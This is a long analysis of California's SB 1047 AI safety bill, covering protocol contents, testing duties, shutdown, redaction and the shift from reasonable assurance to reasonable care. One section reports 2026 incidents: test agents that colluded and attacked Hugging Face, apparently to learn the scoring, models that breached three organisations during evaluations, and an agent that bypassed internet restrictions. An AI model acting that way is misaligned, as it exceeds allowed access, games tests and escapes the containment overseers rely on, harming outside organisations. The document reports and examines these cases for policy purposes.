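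The exclusion left no way to stop copies outside the developer's control if a published model turned out to be dangerous, so the safety of open-source models depended almost entirely on the quality of testing before release.

### Shutting down without causing harm

The enrolled bill also required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on physical security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. This was a sensible addition because an abrupt shutdown could itself endanger people, for example if a power company relied on the model to balance supply and demand.

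The clause did not excuse a developer from having the capability to shut the model down, and it did not rank one risk above the other. A developer could have prepared by keeping a list of customers in sensitive sectors and an older model, from outside the covered family, ready as a replacement. It could also have switched off most uses at once and given hospitals a few hours. Without such preparation, in an emergency the duty to be prompt would have conflicted with the duty to avoid disruption.

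### When the model is the one reaching out

Most of the security duty deals with attackers trying to break in, but in 2026 developers disclosed several incidents in which models acted on systems outside the test or training environment.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations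 during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around restrictions on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

Even if all these models had been above the bill's thresholds, "unauthorized access" would not have covered the incidents, because the term refers to access to the covered model, and here the models gained access to other organisations' computers. "Misuse" also fits poorly, because nobody was using the models to attack those organisations, and saying that a model misused itself would strain the word's meaning.

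"Unsafe post-training modifications" comes closer. The definition included giving a model access to tools or data, so a developer that connected a trained model to hacking tools and left a route open to real systems arguably made an unsafe modification, which its protections should have prevented. This reading would fit Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations best. It fits the September incident less well, because that model was still in training.

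The 5 June text required security to prevent the "escape" of the weights, but the committee deleted that word in June, along with theft and accidental release. Theft was still covered as unauthorized access, but a model copying itself elsewhere was no longer clearly covered. "Escape" remained only in the definition of a safety incident, which also included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Developers had to report such an event if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. None of the 2026 incidents was itself an escape of weights, so even the older wording would not have settled them.

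A developer could not have relied on its defences against thieves to contain a model, either. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models as a distinct kind of insider threat. They say that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against such models, but their draft has no measures specific to them. Some protections, most clearly a network with no outside connections, both keep thieves out and keep a model in. But the speed limit that would make the theft of a two-terabyte file take 18 days would let a ten-kilobyte command through in less than a hundredth of a second.

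The last pre-training duty on the list was the broadest. It required developers to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks of critical harm. The duty applied whether the danger came from an intruder or from the model, so it could have required a developer to contain its test environments. But the state would have had to argue that a model able to break into three companies might one day cause a critical harm, and that the developer should have foreseen it.

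The shutdown duty fits these cases better than the security language does, because it does not depend on who caused the problem. In September, OpenAI stopped the affected training run. In July, the difficulty was knowing there was anything to stop. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely source until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The bill required developers to be able to stop a model promptly, but it did not expressly require them to monitor what a model was doing during training or testing.

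## Writing, testing and publishing the safety and security protocol

The third duty before training was to write the safety and security protocol and put it into effect. Every year, auditors would have compared the company's conduct with its protocol, and a court could have treated the protocol's quality as evidence of reasonable care.

The definition of a protocol was easy to meet. The California Legislature defined it as documented technical and organisational protocols for managing the risks of a model and its derivatives throughout their life. The developer also had to make compliance a condition of training, operating or possessing the model, or of giving outsiders access to it. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, joked that Meta could meet this definition with a document that laughed at safety, as long as it bound the company to laugh. The bill also required a protocol to contain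 nine items, (A) to (I), and such a document would have failed that requirement.

The nine items list topics the protocol must cover but do not prescribe methods. The 5 June text gave the state more control by requiring the protocol to meet any further criteria that the Frontier Model Division set in its guidance. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection deleted that requirement later that month.

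### Items (A) and (B): protections, and rules that outsiders could check

The example run from earlier uses 2 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips and lasts about 58 days. In this example, the company plans to keep the weights on its own servers, sell access to the finished model, and let its own engineers use it.

Under item (A), the company had to specify protections and procedures that, if it implemented them successfully, would amount to reasonable care (the ordinary standard of negligence law) to avoid producing a model or derivative with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A promise to follow industry best practice would not have been enough, because it specifies no protection. A serious entry would have dealt with each kind of critical harm separately. For biological weapons, the company might have committed to removing detailed instructions for growing dangerous pathogens from the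 training data, training the model to refuse related requests, and running a separate program that screens customers' questions and the model's answers. The data filter is especially relevant to the duty to avoid "producing" such a model, because it may prevent the model from becoming dangerous, while refusals and screening make a dangerous model harder to misuse.

The condition "if successfully implemented" would have let a company satisfy the wording by writing that its model would refuse every dangerous request, because the company would have complied if that came true. No developer can guarantee this, so the entry would have protected nobody. A careful developer would have estimated how often each protection might fail and named another that would catch the requests it missed.

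Item (B) required the company to state its rules objectively and in enough detail for the company or an outsider to see readily whether staff had followed them. "We will test the model regularly during training" fails, because two honest people could disagree about whether every three weeks is regular. The company could instead write that its evaluation team tests a saved checkpoint after every 2 × 10^25 operations, which is about every six days, and logs the results within three days. An auditor could look for ten dated entries in the log. Those entries would show only that the tests took place, so a company could meet item (B) with trivial tests and still have a bad protocol.

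### Items (C) and (D): testing the model and altered copies of it

Item (C) required a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate whether the model, or any of its derivatives, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An adequate procedure would name the dangers, the kind of test for each, the people who run it, and what the company does after a bad result. Comparing standard benchmark scores with those of last year's model would not have been enough, since a mathematics score is weak evidence of whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. For biology, the company might compare how far novices get on a harmless laboratory task with the model's help and with only the internet. That comparison suits the bill well, because the definition of critical harm excluded harms from information that ordinary people could reasonably find elsewhere.

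The procedure also had to take safeguards into account "as appropriate". The screening program always runs when customers use the example model through the company's servers, so it makes sense to test the model with that program running. The company should also test without it, in case somebody steals the weights. If a developer planned to publish its weights, test results with the safeguards in place would have been of little use, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

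Under item (D), the company had to describe in detail how its procedure assessed the risks of post-training modifications. A company that planned to test the model only in the form it would sell would have had nothing to describe. In a good entry, the company might commit a team to spending $50,000 on fine-tuning one copy of the model to remove its refusals, and then $1 million on another, giving each copy a web browser and the ability to run code, and repeating the tests from item (C).

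How much of this testing the law required was a matter of judgment. A single test at the upper limit for derivatives, 3 × 10^25 operations, would cost about $52 million at the example's prices and occupy all 100,000 chips for nearly nine days, adding 15% to the computing bill. The $1 million test would add about 0.3%. A court could hardly have expected companies to run the larger test routinely, but it might well have expected the smaller one. The 5 June text required the testing to incorporate modifications by outside experts who were trying to bring out dangerous abilities. The Assembly committee removed that requirement, so a company could have relied on its own staff.

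### Item (E): using the model to alter or build other models

Item (E) required the company to describe in detail how its testing addressed the possibility that someone could use the model, or a derivative, to make post-training modifications or to create another covered model, in a way that might cause or materially enable a critical harm. The 5 June text already contained nearly the same duty, and it remained in every later version.

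This item is separate because ordinary tests measure what a model can do when it is tested. Suppose the example model gives poor advice on attacking power grids but is excellent at machine-learning engineering. A customer could ask it to write the code and prepare the data for fine-tuning a copy of another company's published model so that it refuses fewer requests. The developer's engineers could use it to build the company's next model and unknowingly pass on a flaw. A model running with little supervision might alter a copy of itself. In each case, the danger comes from a model that the original tests never examined.

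Modification was probably the more widespread danger. Creating another covered model from scratch would cost at least $174 million at the example's prices, so only the developer and a few rivals could do it. But fine-tuning can cost a few thousand dollars, and a capable model could make up for a modifier's lack of skill.

"The model is not intended for AI development" would have been a poor entry, and so would a reference to terms of service that forbid such work. Item (E) was about what someone could do with the model, whatever the company intended. An adequate entry for the example run might commit the company to these tests:

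- Give the model an older model's weights, a fixed budget of computing and an instruction to improve that older model at a harmless but difficult skill. Compare the result with what an experienced engineer achieves.
- Ask people with little training in machine learning to remove the refusals from a published model, some with the example model's help and some without it.
- Have the model prepare training data for a successor, with an easy shortcut that would weaken the successor's safeguards, and check whether it takes the shortcut.

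The company would also need to say what it would do with the results. It might write that, if the model matches the engineer in the first test, a person must review every change the model proposes to the next training run.

Item (E) required the company to describe its testing, but any restriction on using the model for AI development had to come from item (A) or from the general duty to take other appropriate measures. Item (E) also mentioned only the creation of another covered model. Distillation, a common way to make a cheap, capable model, trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model would usually fall far below the $100 million threshold, and it would not be a derivative because it is not a copy. A developer could therefore have met item (E) without considering distillation, but would still have had a reason to consider it under item (C), since a model used to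 train a cheaper one to help with weapons may itself be enabling the harm.

### Items (F) to (I): who does what, and when

For the last four items, the company had to describe "in detail" how it would carry out its plans.

| Item | Subject | A vague entry | An adequate entry for the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| (F) | How the developer will fulfil its obligations under the whole act | "We will comply with all applicable law" | Who files each report and statement; a rota of staff who can report a safety incident within 72 hours; an anonymous channel for employees' concerns |
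| (G) | How it intends to implement the required safeguards | "The model will have robust safeguards" | Which team builds the screening program, by what date, and which test the program must pass before any engineer uses the model |
| (H) | The conditions for a full shutdown | "We will shut the model down if it becomes unsafe" | Named triggers, such as signs that someone has copied the weights or that a model under test has reached an outside computer; a duty officer who can order the shutdown alone |
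| (I) | The procedure for changing the protocol | "We may update this document at any time" | Two senior officers approve each change and record their reasons; a change that weakens a protection takes effect only after 30 days |

The safeguards in item (G) are among the obligations in item (F). thezvi presumed that the drafters repeated them to close loopholes. Item (H) could have partly made up for the lack of an express duty to monitor a model during training and testing. If a company lists an outside connection as a trigger, it has to watch for outside connections for the trigger to work.

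The 30-day wait in the last row goes beyond what the bill required. Under the enrolled bill, a developer that materially changed its protocol had 30 days after the change to publish the new version. It could have weakened a rule, used the model the next day and told the public four weeks later. The change would still have had to be consistent with reasonable care, but outsiders could have objected only after it was made.

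### Following the protocol as written

The developer had to make sure that its staff implemented the protocol "as written". It also had to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance by employees and contractors, and for monitoring and reporting on implementation. The legislature did not define "senior" or specify who should receive the reports. A sensible company would have chosen somebody who could delay a launch and did not answer to the person in charge of it.

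If a company must follow its protocol literally, it breaks the protocol when a cluster failure delays the six-day test by a week, even though nobody is in danger. Precise rules are easier to break, so lawyers would have had a reason to prefer vague ones, but item (B) called for precision. A company could have kept a rule precise and made it harder to break by writing in exceptions, for example by allowing a delay of up to four days if an officer records the cause.

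The developer had to review the protocol every year to account for changes in the model's capabilities and in industry best practices, and modify it if necessary. The enrolled bill listed this duty and the duty to retain records among those to be met "before beginning to initially train", which, read literally, makes no sense for a yearly review. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* more sensibly treats the whole list as applying "prior to and during training". For the example run, the first yearly review could have fallen about ten months after training ended, so only the separate duties before use would have forced the company to reconsider its protocol as soon as it had a finished model.

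### Publication and the three grounds for redaction

The bill required the developer to "conspicuously publish" a redacted copy of its protocol and send the same copy to the Attorney General, who could ask for the full version. The California Public Records Act, which lets the public request government documents, would not have applied to protocols that the Attorney General received this way.

The requirement to publish the protocol was new in August. Before that, the developer would have had to send the full protocol to the Frontier Model Division, and any updates within 10 business days. Calvin explained that public release replaced filing when the Division was removed from the bill, so the state would no longer have automatically received a full copy, but the public would have been able to read a partial one. thezvi saw transparency as the main thing the bill added to existing law, because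 outsiders would know when companies were training such models and could criticise a poor plan before anything went wrong. Because developers would have had to publish before training, rivals could also have learned from a new protocol that a large run was coming, though the company did not have to disclose its size or date.

A developer could redact a passage only where this was reasonably necessary to protect one of three things:

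- Public safety. The example company could have withheld the exact questions in its biological weapons tests, which might themselves teach something dangerous.
- Trade secrets, which in California means information that has economic value because others do not know it and that the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The recipe for an unusually good data filter would probably have qualified.
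- Information that is confidential under state or federal law, such as some personal details of staff.

The company could not have redacted weak shutdown conditions or a thin testing procedure merely to avoid embarrassment. But it would have made the first judgment about which redactions were "reasonably necessary", and a plausible claim of trade secrecy could have covered much of a testing procedure. Calvin expected the yearly audits to help prevent unjustified redactions, since auditors would see the full text. That is a reasonable check, but it would have come too late for readers who wanted to judge the plan before the training run.

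### Why the specific tests moved from before training to before use

Until August, the bill required the protocol to be much more definite about testing. In the Assembly committee's June text, item (C) required the developer to identify "specific tests and test results" sufficient to show that the model and its derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk. A tenth item required enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. The developer had to settle all of this before training began.

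In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) objected that because a frontier training run may last several months, a developer cannot describe in advance, completely and reproducibly, every test it will run on the finished model. Anthropic compared protocols to "wet clay", because companies were still learning how to write them, and warned that rigid rules could lock the industry into poor practices. It said its leaders had worked for months on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework of the same kind, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities.

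Anthropic proposed going further, so that companies would have to publish a protocol but the state would not prescribe or enforce its content. The legislature kept the list of required contents but let developers specify the tests later. Under the enrolled bill, a developer had to identify only a testing procedure before training, then record the specific tests and results before using the model, in enough detail for others to replicate them. Calvin gave much the same reason as Anthropic, that testing can be iterative and a developer might not be able to specify the tests upfront.

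Anthropic had a commercial interest in looser rules, but its argument is sound as far as it goes. During the 58 days of the example run, researchers could publish a new way of getting round a model's refusals, and the company ought to add a test for it. A complete list of tests written before training would then be out of date by the end of the run.

The enrolled bill dropped the commitment to a pass mark. Suppose a company writes before training that it will treat the model as safe if its help raises novices' success at the laboratory task by no more than 5 percentage points, and the tests then show a rise of 9 points. Under the June text, the company would have had to explain why it was departing from its own standard, or change the protocol and send the new version to the state. Under the enrolled bill, it could have set the limit at 10 points after seeing the result, and nobody outside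 the company would have known that the limit had been lower.

The duty to record tests would not have caught every such case. It covered the tests and results "used in the assessment", so a company could have argued that it did not have to record a test it ran and then discarded. The enrolled bill also did not require the company to publish the records, although thezvi summarised it as requiring publication of test results. An auditor could have examined the records and tried to repeat the tests, but the public would have had to rely on the redacted audit report.

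Anthropic's point does not explain why the legislature dropped advance commitments altogether. The bill's categories of critical harm would not change during training, so a developer could name at least one test and one pass mark for each before training began and add more later. A careful company could still have done this voluntarily, and it would have been an obvious way to make the testing rules objective under item (B).

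### The duties that waited until use

Before the finished model went into use, the company had to assess it, record the tests and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It also had to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the actions of the model and its derivatives, and any resulting critical harm, to the model or derivative responsible.

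The attribution duty matters when, for example, an automated program breaks into a hospital's computers and investigators need to know which model was running it. The example company could log every request and attach a digital signature to each action its model takes on outside systems. This is much harder with published weights, because whoever runs the model can delete the logs and strip out the signature. The bill allowed for this difficulty by qualifying the duty with both "reasonable care" and "to the extent reasonably possible". The 5 June text would also have required developers to make harms traceable to the responsible user, but the Assembly committee dropped this in June. A developer that could prove its model did the damage would then have met the duty without knowing which user was responsible.

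The assessment covered whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, while the ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk depended on the risk left after safeguards. If the example model could give expert help with a dangerous virus without safeguards, the company would have had to record that the model was capable of enabling a critical harm. It could still have sold access if its screening reduced the risk to a reasonable level, but publishing the model's weights would have been far harder to justify.

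### Where evaluation ended and internal use began

The enrolled bill exempted only uses "exclusively related" to training the model, evaluating it reasonably, or complying with state or federal law. The exemption solved a problem in earlier versions such as the June text, under which the developer had to assess a model "before using" it, although testing a model requires using it. Anthropic raised a related "catch-22" in which the developer might not have been allowed to give the model to outside testers until it had been tested. The August amendments removed both problems.

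The exemption also made it clear that work inside the company counted as use. In July, Foley & Lardner (2024) had pointed out that the bill prohibited risky commercial or public use but did not mention private use, which left the position of companies with in-house models unclear. In the enrolled bill, the prohibition covered every use outside the exemption, whether or not a customer was involved.

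For the example run, the line would have fallen roughly as follows:

| Activity | Would the duties before use have applied? |
|---|---|
| Testing a checkpoint during the run | No, this is evaluation |
| Training the model further to refuse dangerous requests | No, this is training |
| Giving an outside laboratory access so that it can look for dangerous abilities | No, this is evaluation, provided it is reasonable |
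| Letting engineers use the model to fix the company's billing software | Yes |
| A trial in which 500 employees do their normal work with the model while researchers watch for problems | Probably yes, because the purpose is not *exclusively* evaluation |
| Using the model to write training code for the company's next model | Probably yes, because the exemption covered training of "the covered model", not of a successor |

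The last row matters most because a company may want to use a new model to work on its successor as soon as training ends. The testing described under item (E) would have been directly relevant to the assessment required before that use.

The word "reasonable" before "evaluation" could also have mattered. If the bill had been law and had covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the state could have argued that a test without working containment was not a reasonable evaluation. The test would then have counted as *using* the model, and OpenAI should have assessed the model and taken care over safeguards beforehand. OpenAI could have answered that a containment failure alone does not make an evaluation unreasonable, and the bill had no definition that a court could use to decide.

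### Duties that fitted an unreleased model badly

Internal use of a model triggered the duties to assess and safeguard it, but some documentation duties depended on commercial or public availability. The developer had to keep its full protocol and test records for as long as the model was "made available for commercial, public, or foreseeably public use plus five years". If the developer never released the model, that period never began. Read literally, the bill could have let the developer delete its test records at once, or required it to keep them for five years from a date the bill did not specify. The second reading fits the bill's purpose better, because the records are most useful when harm is discovered late.

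Statements to the Attorney General had a similar gap. A statement of compliance was due within 30 days of the first use outside training and evaluation, so internal use was enough. Further statements were due every year, but only while the model or a derivative that the developer controlled remained in, or available for, "commercial or public use". The legislature did not define commercial use. The state would surely have argued that a company writing its products with an in-house model was using it commercially, and arguably it would be. The company could have replied that the legislature must have chosen the different wording deliberately, since the 30-day rule covered any use outside training and evaluation.

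| Duty | Model only tested | Model used in-house | Model released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt, follow, publish and review the protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess, record tests, safeguard, attribute | No | Yes | Yes |
| Statement within 30 days of first use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly statement | No | Only if in-house work is "commercial use" | Yes |
| Keep records for a fixed period | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

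Oddly, if a company kept a model in-house because it was too dangerous to release, the state would have received one statement about it, in its first month of use, and perhaps none afterwards, however much the company came to rely on it. The yearly audit would have been the main regular check, because it did not depend on release.

### How company frameworks compare

In its 2024 letter, Anthropic called the bill's protocols "broadly similar in spirit" to the frameworks that it, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the coding company Magic had already adopted voluntarily. Under these frameworks, a company assesses each new generation of models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, and adopts stronger protections when a model crosses a threshold. SB 1047 set no capability thresholds, but a developer could have used its own as the testing procedure under item (C). By the time of the letter, Anthropic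 had applied its policy to two product launches and judged the burden reasonable for any company able to train a covered model. This weakens the claim that such protocols were unworkable, though Anthropic controlled the contents of the policy it was describing.

A company can also abandon a voluntary commitment, as Anthropic has since done. It rewrote its policy with effect from 24 February 2026, and the new version, set out in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is based on published roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

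Anthropic's old pledge went further than SB 1047 on training, because the enrolled bill prohibited only using or releasing a dangerous model, not training one. The new policy is weaker than the bill on use and release, where the bill made no exception for a developer whose rivals were close behind. SB 1047 would not have stopped Anthropic from rewriting its protocol. Anthropic would have had to publish any material change within 30 days and keep all nine of the required contents, and no change to the protocol could have removed the bill's prohibition on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

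OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how a capability threshold could have worked alongside the bill. On 1 September 2026 the company named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and said that only a small group of testers would get access to its full cyber abilities, according to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Had SB 1047 applied, a finding like that would have made it very hard to deny that the model was "reasonably capable" of enabling a critical harm. Before its own engineers used the model for ordinary work, OpenAI would have had to defend its access restrictions as enough to make the remaining risk reasonable. In August it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming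 model Astra* (2026). Under the bill, it would have needed suitable safeguards before that work started.

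## Why "reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care"

Item (A) of the protocol, the clause on protections, had stricter wording for most of 2024. Until 19 August, the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a dangerous model. In the enrolled bill, it had to set out protections that would amount to "reasonable care". Earlier versions also contained the phrase "reasonably exclude the possibility", which appeared alongside "reasonable assurance" for months, so the three phrases did not simply replace one another in turn.

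### Which version changed which words

Wiener's original text of 7 February, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), already required the protocol to provide reasonable assurance. The assurance was that a developer who followed the protocol either would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or would have safeguards sufficient to prevent critical harms. The bill used the phrase "reasonably exclude the possibility" for the determination that exempted a developer from most duties and for the tests that the protocol had to name.

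The legislature kept this arrangement through the spring. On 5 June, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Amended / Bill* (2024) replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance". It also slightly loosened the protocol clause, requiring safeguards to prevent an "unreasonable risk" of critical harms, whereas the February version required them to prevent the harms themselves. The August amendments introduced reasonable care, and Calvin confirms that it replaced reasonable assurance throughout the bill.

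| Printed version | Escape from most duties | What the protocol had to achieve | Tests named in the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February to 16 May | Reasonably exclude the possibility | Reasonable assurance | Reasonably exclude the possibility |
| 5 June | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance |
| 20 June and 3 July | Abolished | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance |
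| 19 August onward | Abolished | Reasonable care | Reasonable care |

### The June and enrolled clauses side by side

The next table compares the June clause with the final one. The June text comes from the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the final text comes from the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024).

| Part of the clause | June text | Enrolled bill |
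|---|---|---|
| What the protocol does | "provides reasonable assurance" | "Specifies protections and procedures" |
| On what condition | The developer complies with the protocol | The developer implements the protections successfully |
| What follows | The developer "will not produce" a model or derivative that poses the risk below | The developer meets its "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" one |
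| The risk | An unreasonable risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm | An unreasonable risk of "causing or materially enabling" a critical harm |
| What the tests do | Provide reasonable assurance that the model and its derivatives do not pose the risk | Take "reasonable care to evaluate" whether they do |

The June clause requires a company to have good grounds for believing that the finished model will not pose an unreasonable risk. The enrolled clause concerns the company's conduct, so a company can meet it and still produce a dangerous model, provided it did what a reasonable developer would have done to avoid that. Similarly, a hospital can promise that its surgeons will follow good practice without promising that the patient will recover.

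Reasonable care and reasonable assurance need different evidence. A company can prove care with records of what its staff did, what they spent and which warnings they acted on. To support assurance about the model, it needs data on the model's behaviour and a reason to think the model will behave the same way once millions of people are using it.

### How auditors and nuclear regulators use the phrase

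Reasonable assurance is an established term in fields where someone must vouch for a result. Auditors of American public companies must obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to matter to investors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which writes the rules for these audits, has described this as a high but not absolute level of assurance. Under its rules, an auditor works with due professional care in order to obtain reasonable assurance. Even a diligent auditor cannot vouch for the accounts if a company has lost half its records, and has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

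The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, may allow a reactor to operate only if there is reasonable assurance that it will not endanger public health and safety. A federal appeals court held in 1976 that this standard does not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

The Commission's permit to *build* a reactor is a closer parallel to a duty before training. The Commission can grant one while some safety questions are still open, if the applicant has a research programme to answer them and there is reasonable assurance that the answers will come before construction ends. The June clause had no similar intermediate step, which would have let a company start training before its safety tests were ready, as long as it had good reason to expect them in time.

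In auditing and nuclear licensing, an outsider decides whether there is reasonable assurance and can withhold approval. Under the June text of SB 1047, the developer would have provided its own assurance, and accredited auditors would have become compulsory only in 2028. Nuclear engineers can also estimate how often a pump fails because thousands of pumps have run for decades, while no developer had comparable records for models larger than any yet built.

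### A careful developer that cannot measure the risk

The difference between the standards matters most when a company has taken every sensible precaution and nobody can yet measure the remaining risk. Suppose the company in the example run implements every protection in its protocol and hires outside testers. The testers try 3,000 times to get weapons instructions out of the model and fail every time.

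This result is good, but it does not establish that the model is safe. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. With 3,000 attempts, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If 100,000 people later make similar attempts, the test result is compatible with about 100 successes. The calculation also assumes that the testers' methods resemble those of real attackers. Attackers will have years to find something the testers missed, and the company cannot quantify the chance that they will.

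The planned protocol has the same weakness, because the company has to write it before it has a model to test. Under the enrolled wording, this weakness would not have stopped the company from training. The protocol would have described reasonable care if a reasonable developer could have done no more.

Under the June wording, whether a company that did its best could still fail to comply depends on how a court would have read "reasonable". If "reasonable assurance" meant what it means in auditing and nuclear licensing, it required a minimum level of confidence. A company that could not reach that level could not comply, however hard it tried, and its protocol would have been defective before training began. On a softer reading, the phrase required only as much confidence as current science allowed, and the company would have complied. The bill stated that the phrase did not mean "full certainty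 or practical certainty", but this excluded only the most extreme demand. The stricter reading seems better, since the softer one makes reasonable assurance mean the same as reasonable care, but no court ever ruled on the question.

The August change mattered more because of an earlier deletion. The Assembly committee had already removed the ban on starting to train while an unreasonable risk remained, so the assurance clause was the only provision left that could plausibly have stopped a training run on the grounds that nobody could show the result would be safe. The August amendments removed the assurance requirement too. The state could still have argued that a reasonable developer would not have started the run, but courts are usually much more willing to find fault with how someone did something than with the decision to do it.

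### The ban on using or releasing a dangerous model

The legislature kept the ban in section 22603(c) on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and this provision did not mention care.

The Assembly committee had deliberately made the ban firm in June. Before then, the bill required a developer to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Merriam-Webster defines "refrain" partly as keeping oneself from following a passing impulse, and the committee's staff worried that a developer might only have to try its best not to release the model. The committee therefore replaced the phrase with a plain prohibition.

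The careful company in the example could therefore have trained its model, but before using it would still have had to consider whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. If it was, having taken every precaution would not have been enough. But deciding whether a risk is unreasonable usually involves weighing it against the benefits of the activity and the burden of reducing it, which brings the test close to negligence again. The state would also normally have had to prove its case, which would have tended to help the developer where nobody could measure the risk. Under a strict reading of the June protocol clause, the same uncertainty would have counted against the developer.

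In June, the ban covered an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause or enable a critical harm. The enrolled bill changed this to an unreasonable risk that a model "will" cause or materially enable one. The change from "can" to "will" shifted the focus from what a model is able to do to what is likely to happen, which gave more weight to safeguards. A model with dangerous abilities but excellent safeguards would have had a better chance of avoiding the ban under the enrolled text.

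### The sponsors' case for the change

Calvin gave two reasons for the change. The first was that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm, so the bill should focus on testing and reducing risk. The second was that reasonable care is the most common standard in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, so courts already know how to apply it. thezvi, who supported the bill, added that nobody would have to "prove" anything or prevent every harm.

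The first reason is persuasive for the period before training, when a company has no model to examine. It is weaker for the finished model, since a company surprised by its own model may have good reason to delay release. The sponsors did not have to resolve this question, because the ban on use and release remained.

The second reason has a drawback, which is that the new standard added little to existing law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) notes that California law already made people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A developer that carelessly helped to cause a disaster could have been sued even without SB 1047. After the August amendments, the bill's main additions were the specific things a developer had to do and publish, and the state's power to enforce them.

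### Those who thought the bill was weaker

Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, said the August changes loosened legal liability, but accepted that the bill's basic framework was intact. It also wrongly claimed that the Attorney General could now seek a court order only after a catastrophe. According to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), a court could still order a developer to deal with an unreasonable risk before any critical harm occurred, for instance by fixing a serious vulnerability before continuing to sell access.

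A better argument that the change weakened the bill is that a court judging reasonable care would have considered, among other factors, whether a developer's protocol was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. If none of them knew how to measure a danger, none would have looked careless by comparison. Under reasonable assurance, a company could not have used its rivals' ignorance as an excuse. The sponsors could reply that a standard nobody can meet would either stop all training above the threshold or, more probably, lead courts to weaken it. They had drafted SB 1047 to regulate large training runs, and a provision that halted them indefinitely would have been hard to pass and even more difficult to defend.

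### Those who thought it was still too vague

Some opponents objected to both standards. Eight of California's 52 members of Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote in August to oppose the bill. Lofgren had also written to Wiener on her own. Crouse (2024) reports in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* that the eight thought it was too early for standardized evaluations of AI because NIST and other agencies were still developing them. They expected the bill to create unnecessary risks for California's economy and do very little for public safety.

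The lack of agreed evaluations was a strong objection to reasonable assurance, because a company can hardly vouch for a model that nobody has agreed how to test. It was a weaker objection to reasonable care, which does not require a standard test and becomes more demanding as knowledge improves. In 2024 a developer might have met the reasonable care standard with a set of imperfect tests, but by 2026 a court could have expected much more.

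The members were right that developers would have had little guidance at first. The Government Operations Agency had until 1 January 2027 to issue its guidance, about two years after the law would have taken effect. Until then, companies would have relied on federal guidance and on one another's practices. Surgeons and carmakers are also held to a standard that courts apply afterwards, but they can consult many decided cases, while AI developers had almost none. Wiener answered calls for delay by saying that Congress was "gridlocked" on AI regulation, so California had to act on the risks it could foresee.

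### Weil's case for strict liability

In May 2024, before the June and August changes, the law professor Gabriel Weil published *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*. He considered the required precautions sensible but saw a deeper problem with the bill. Nobody knew how to make these systems safe, so a company could follow every known practice and still cause a catastrophe. He thought it would be "extraordinarily difficult" to prove that safety measures had failed to provide reasonable assurance if nobody had yet thought of better ones. He therefore expected something like the softer reading of the phrase to apply. If he was right, the public lost less protection in the August change than it seemed, because a careful developer would have escaped liability under either wording.

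Weil proposed strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it was not at fault. Courts already apply this to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting and hazardous waste disposal. Under the test Weil quotes, the activity must be uncommon and must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The careful developer fits the second condition almost exactly. Strict liability would give a company a reason to look for precautions that no regulator or court had thought of, because it would have to pay for harm from any remaining risk.

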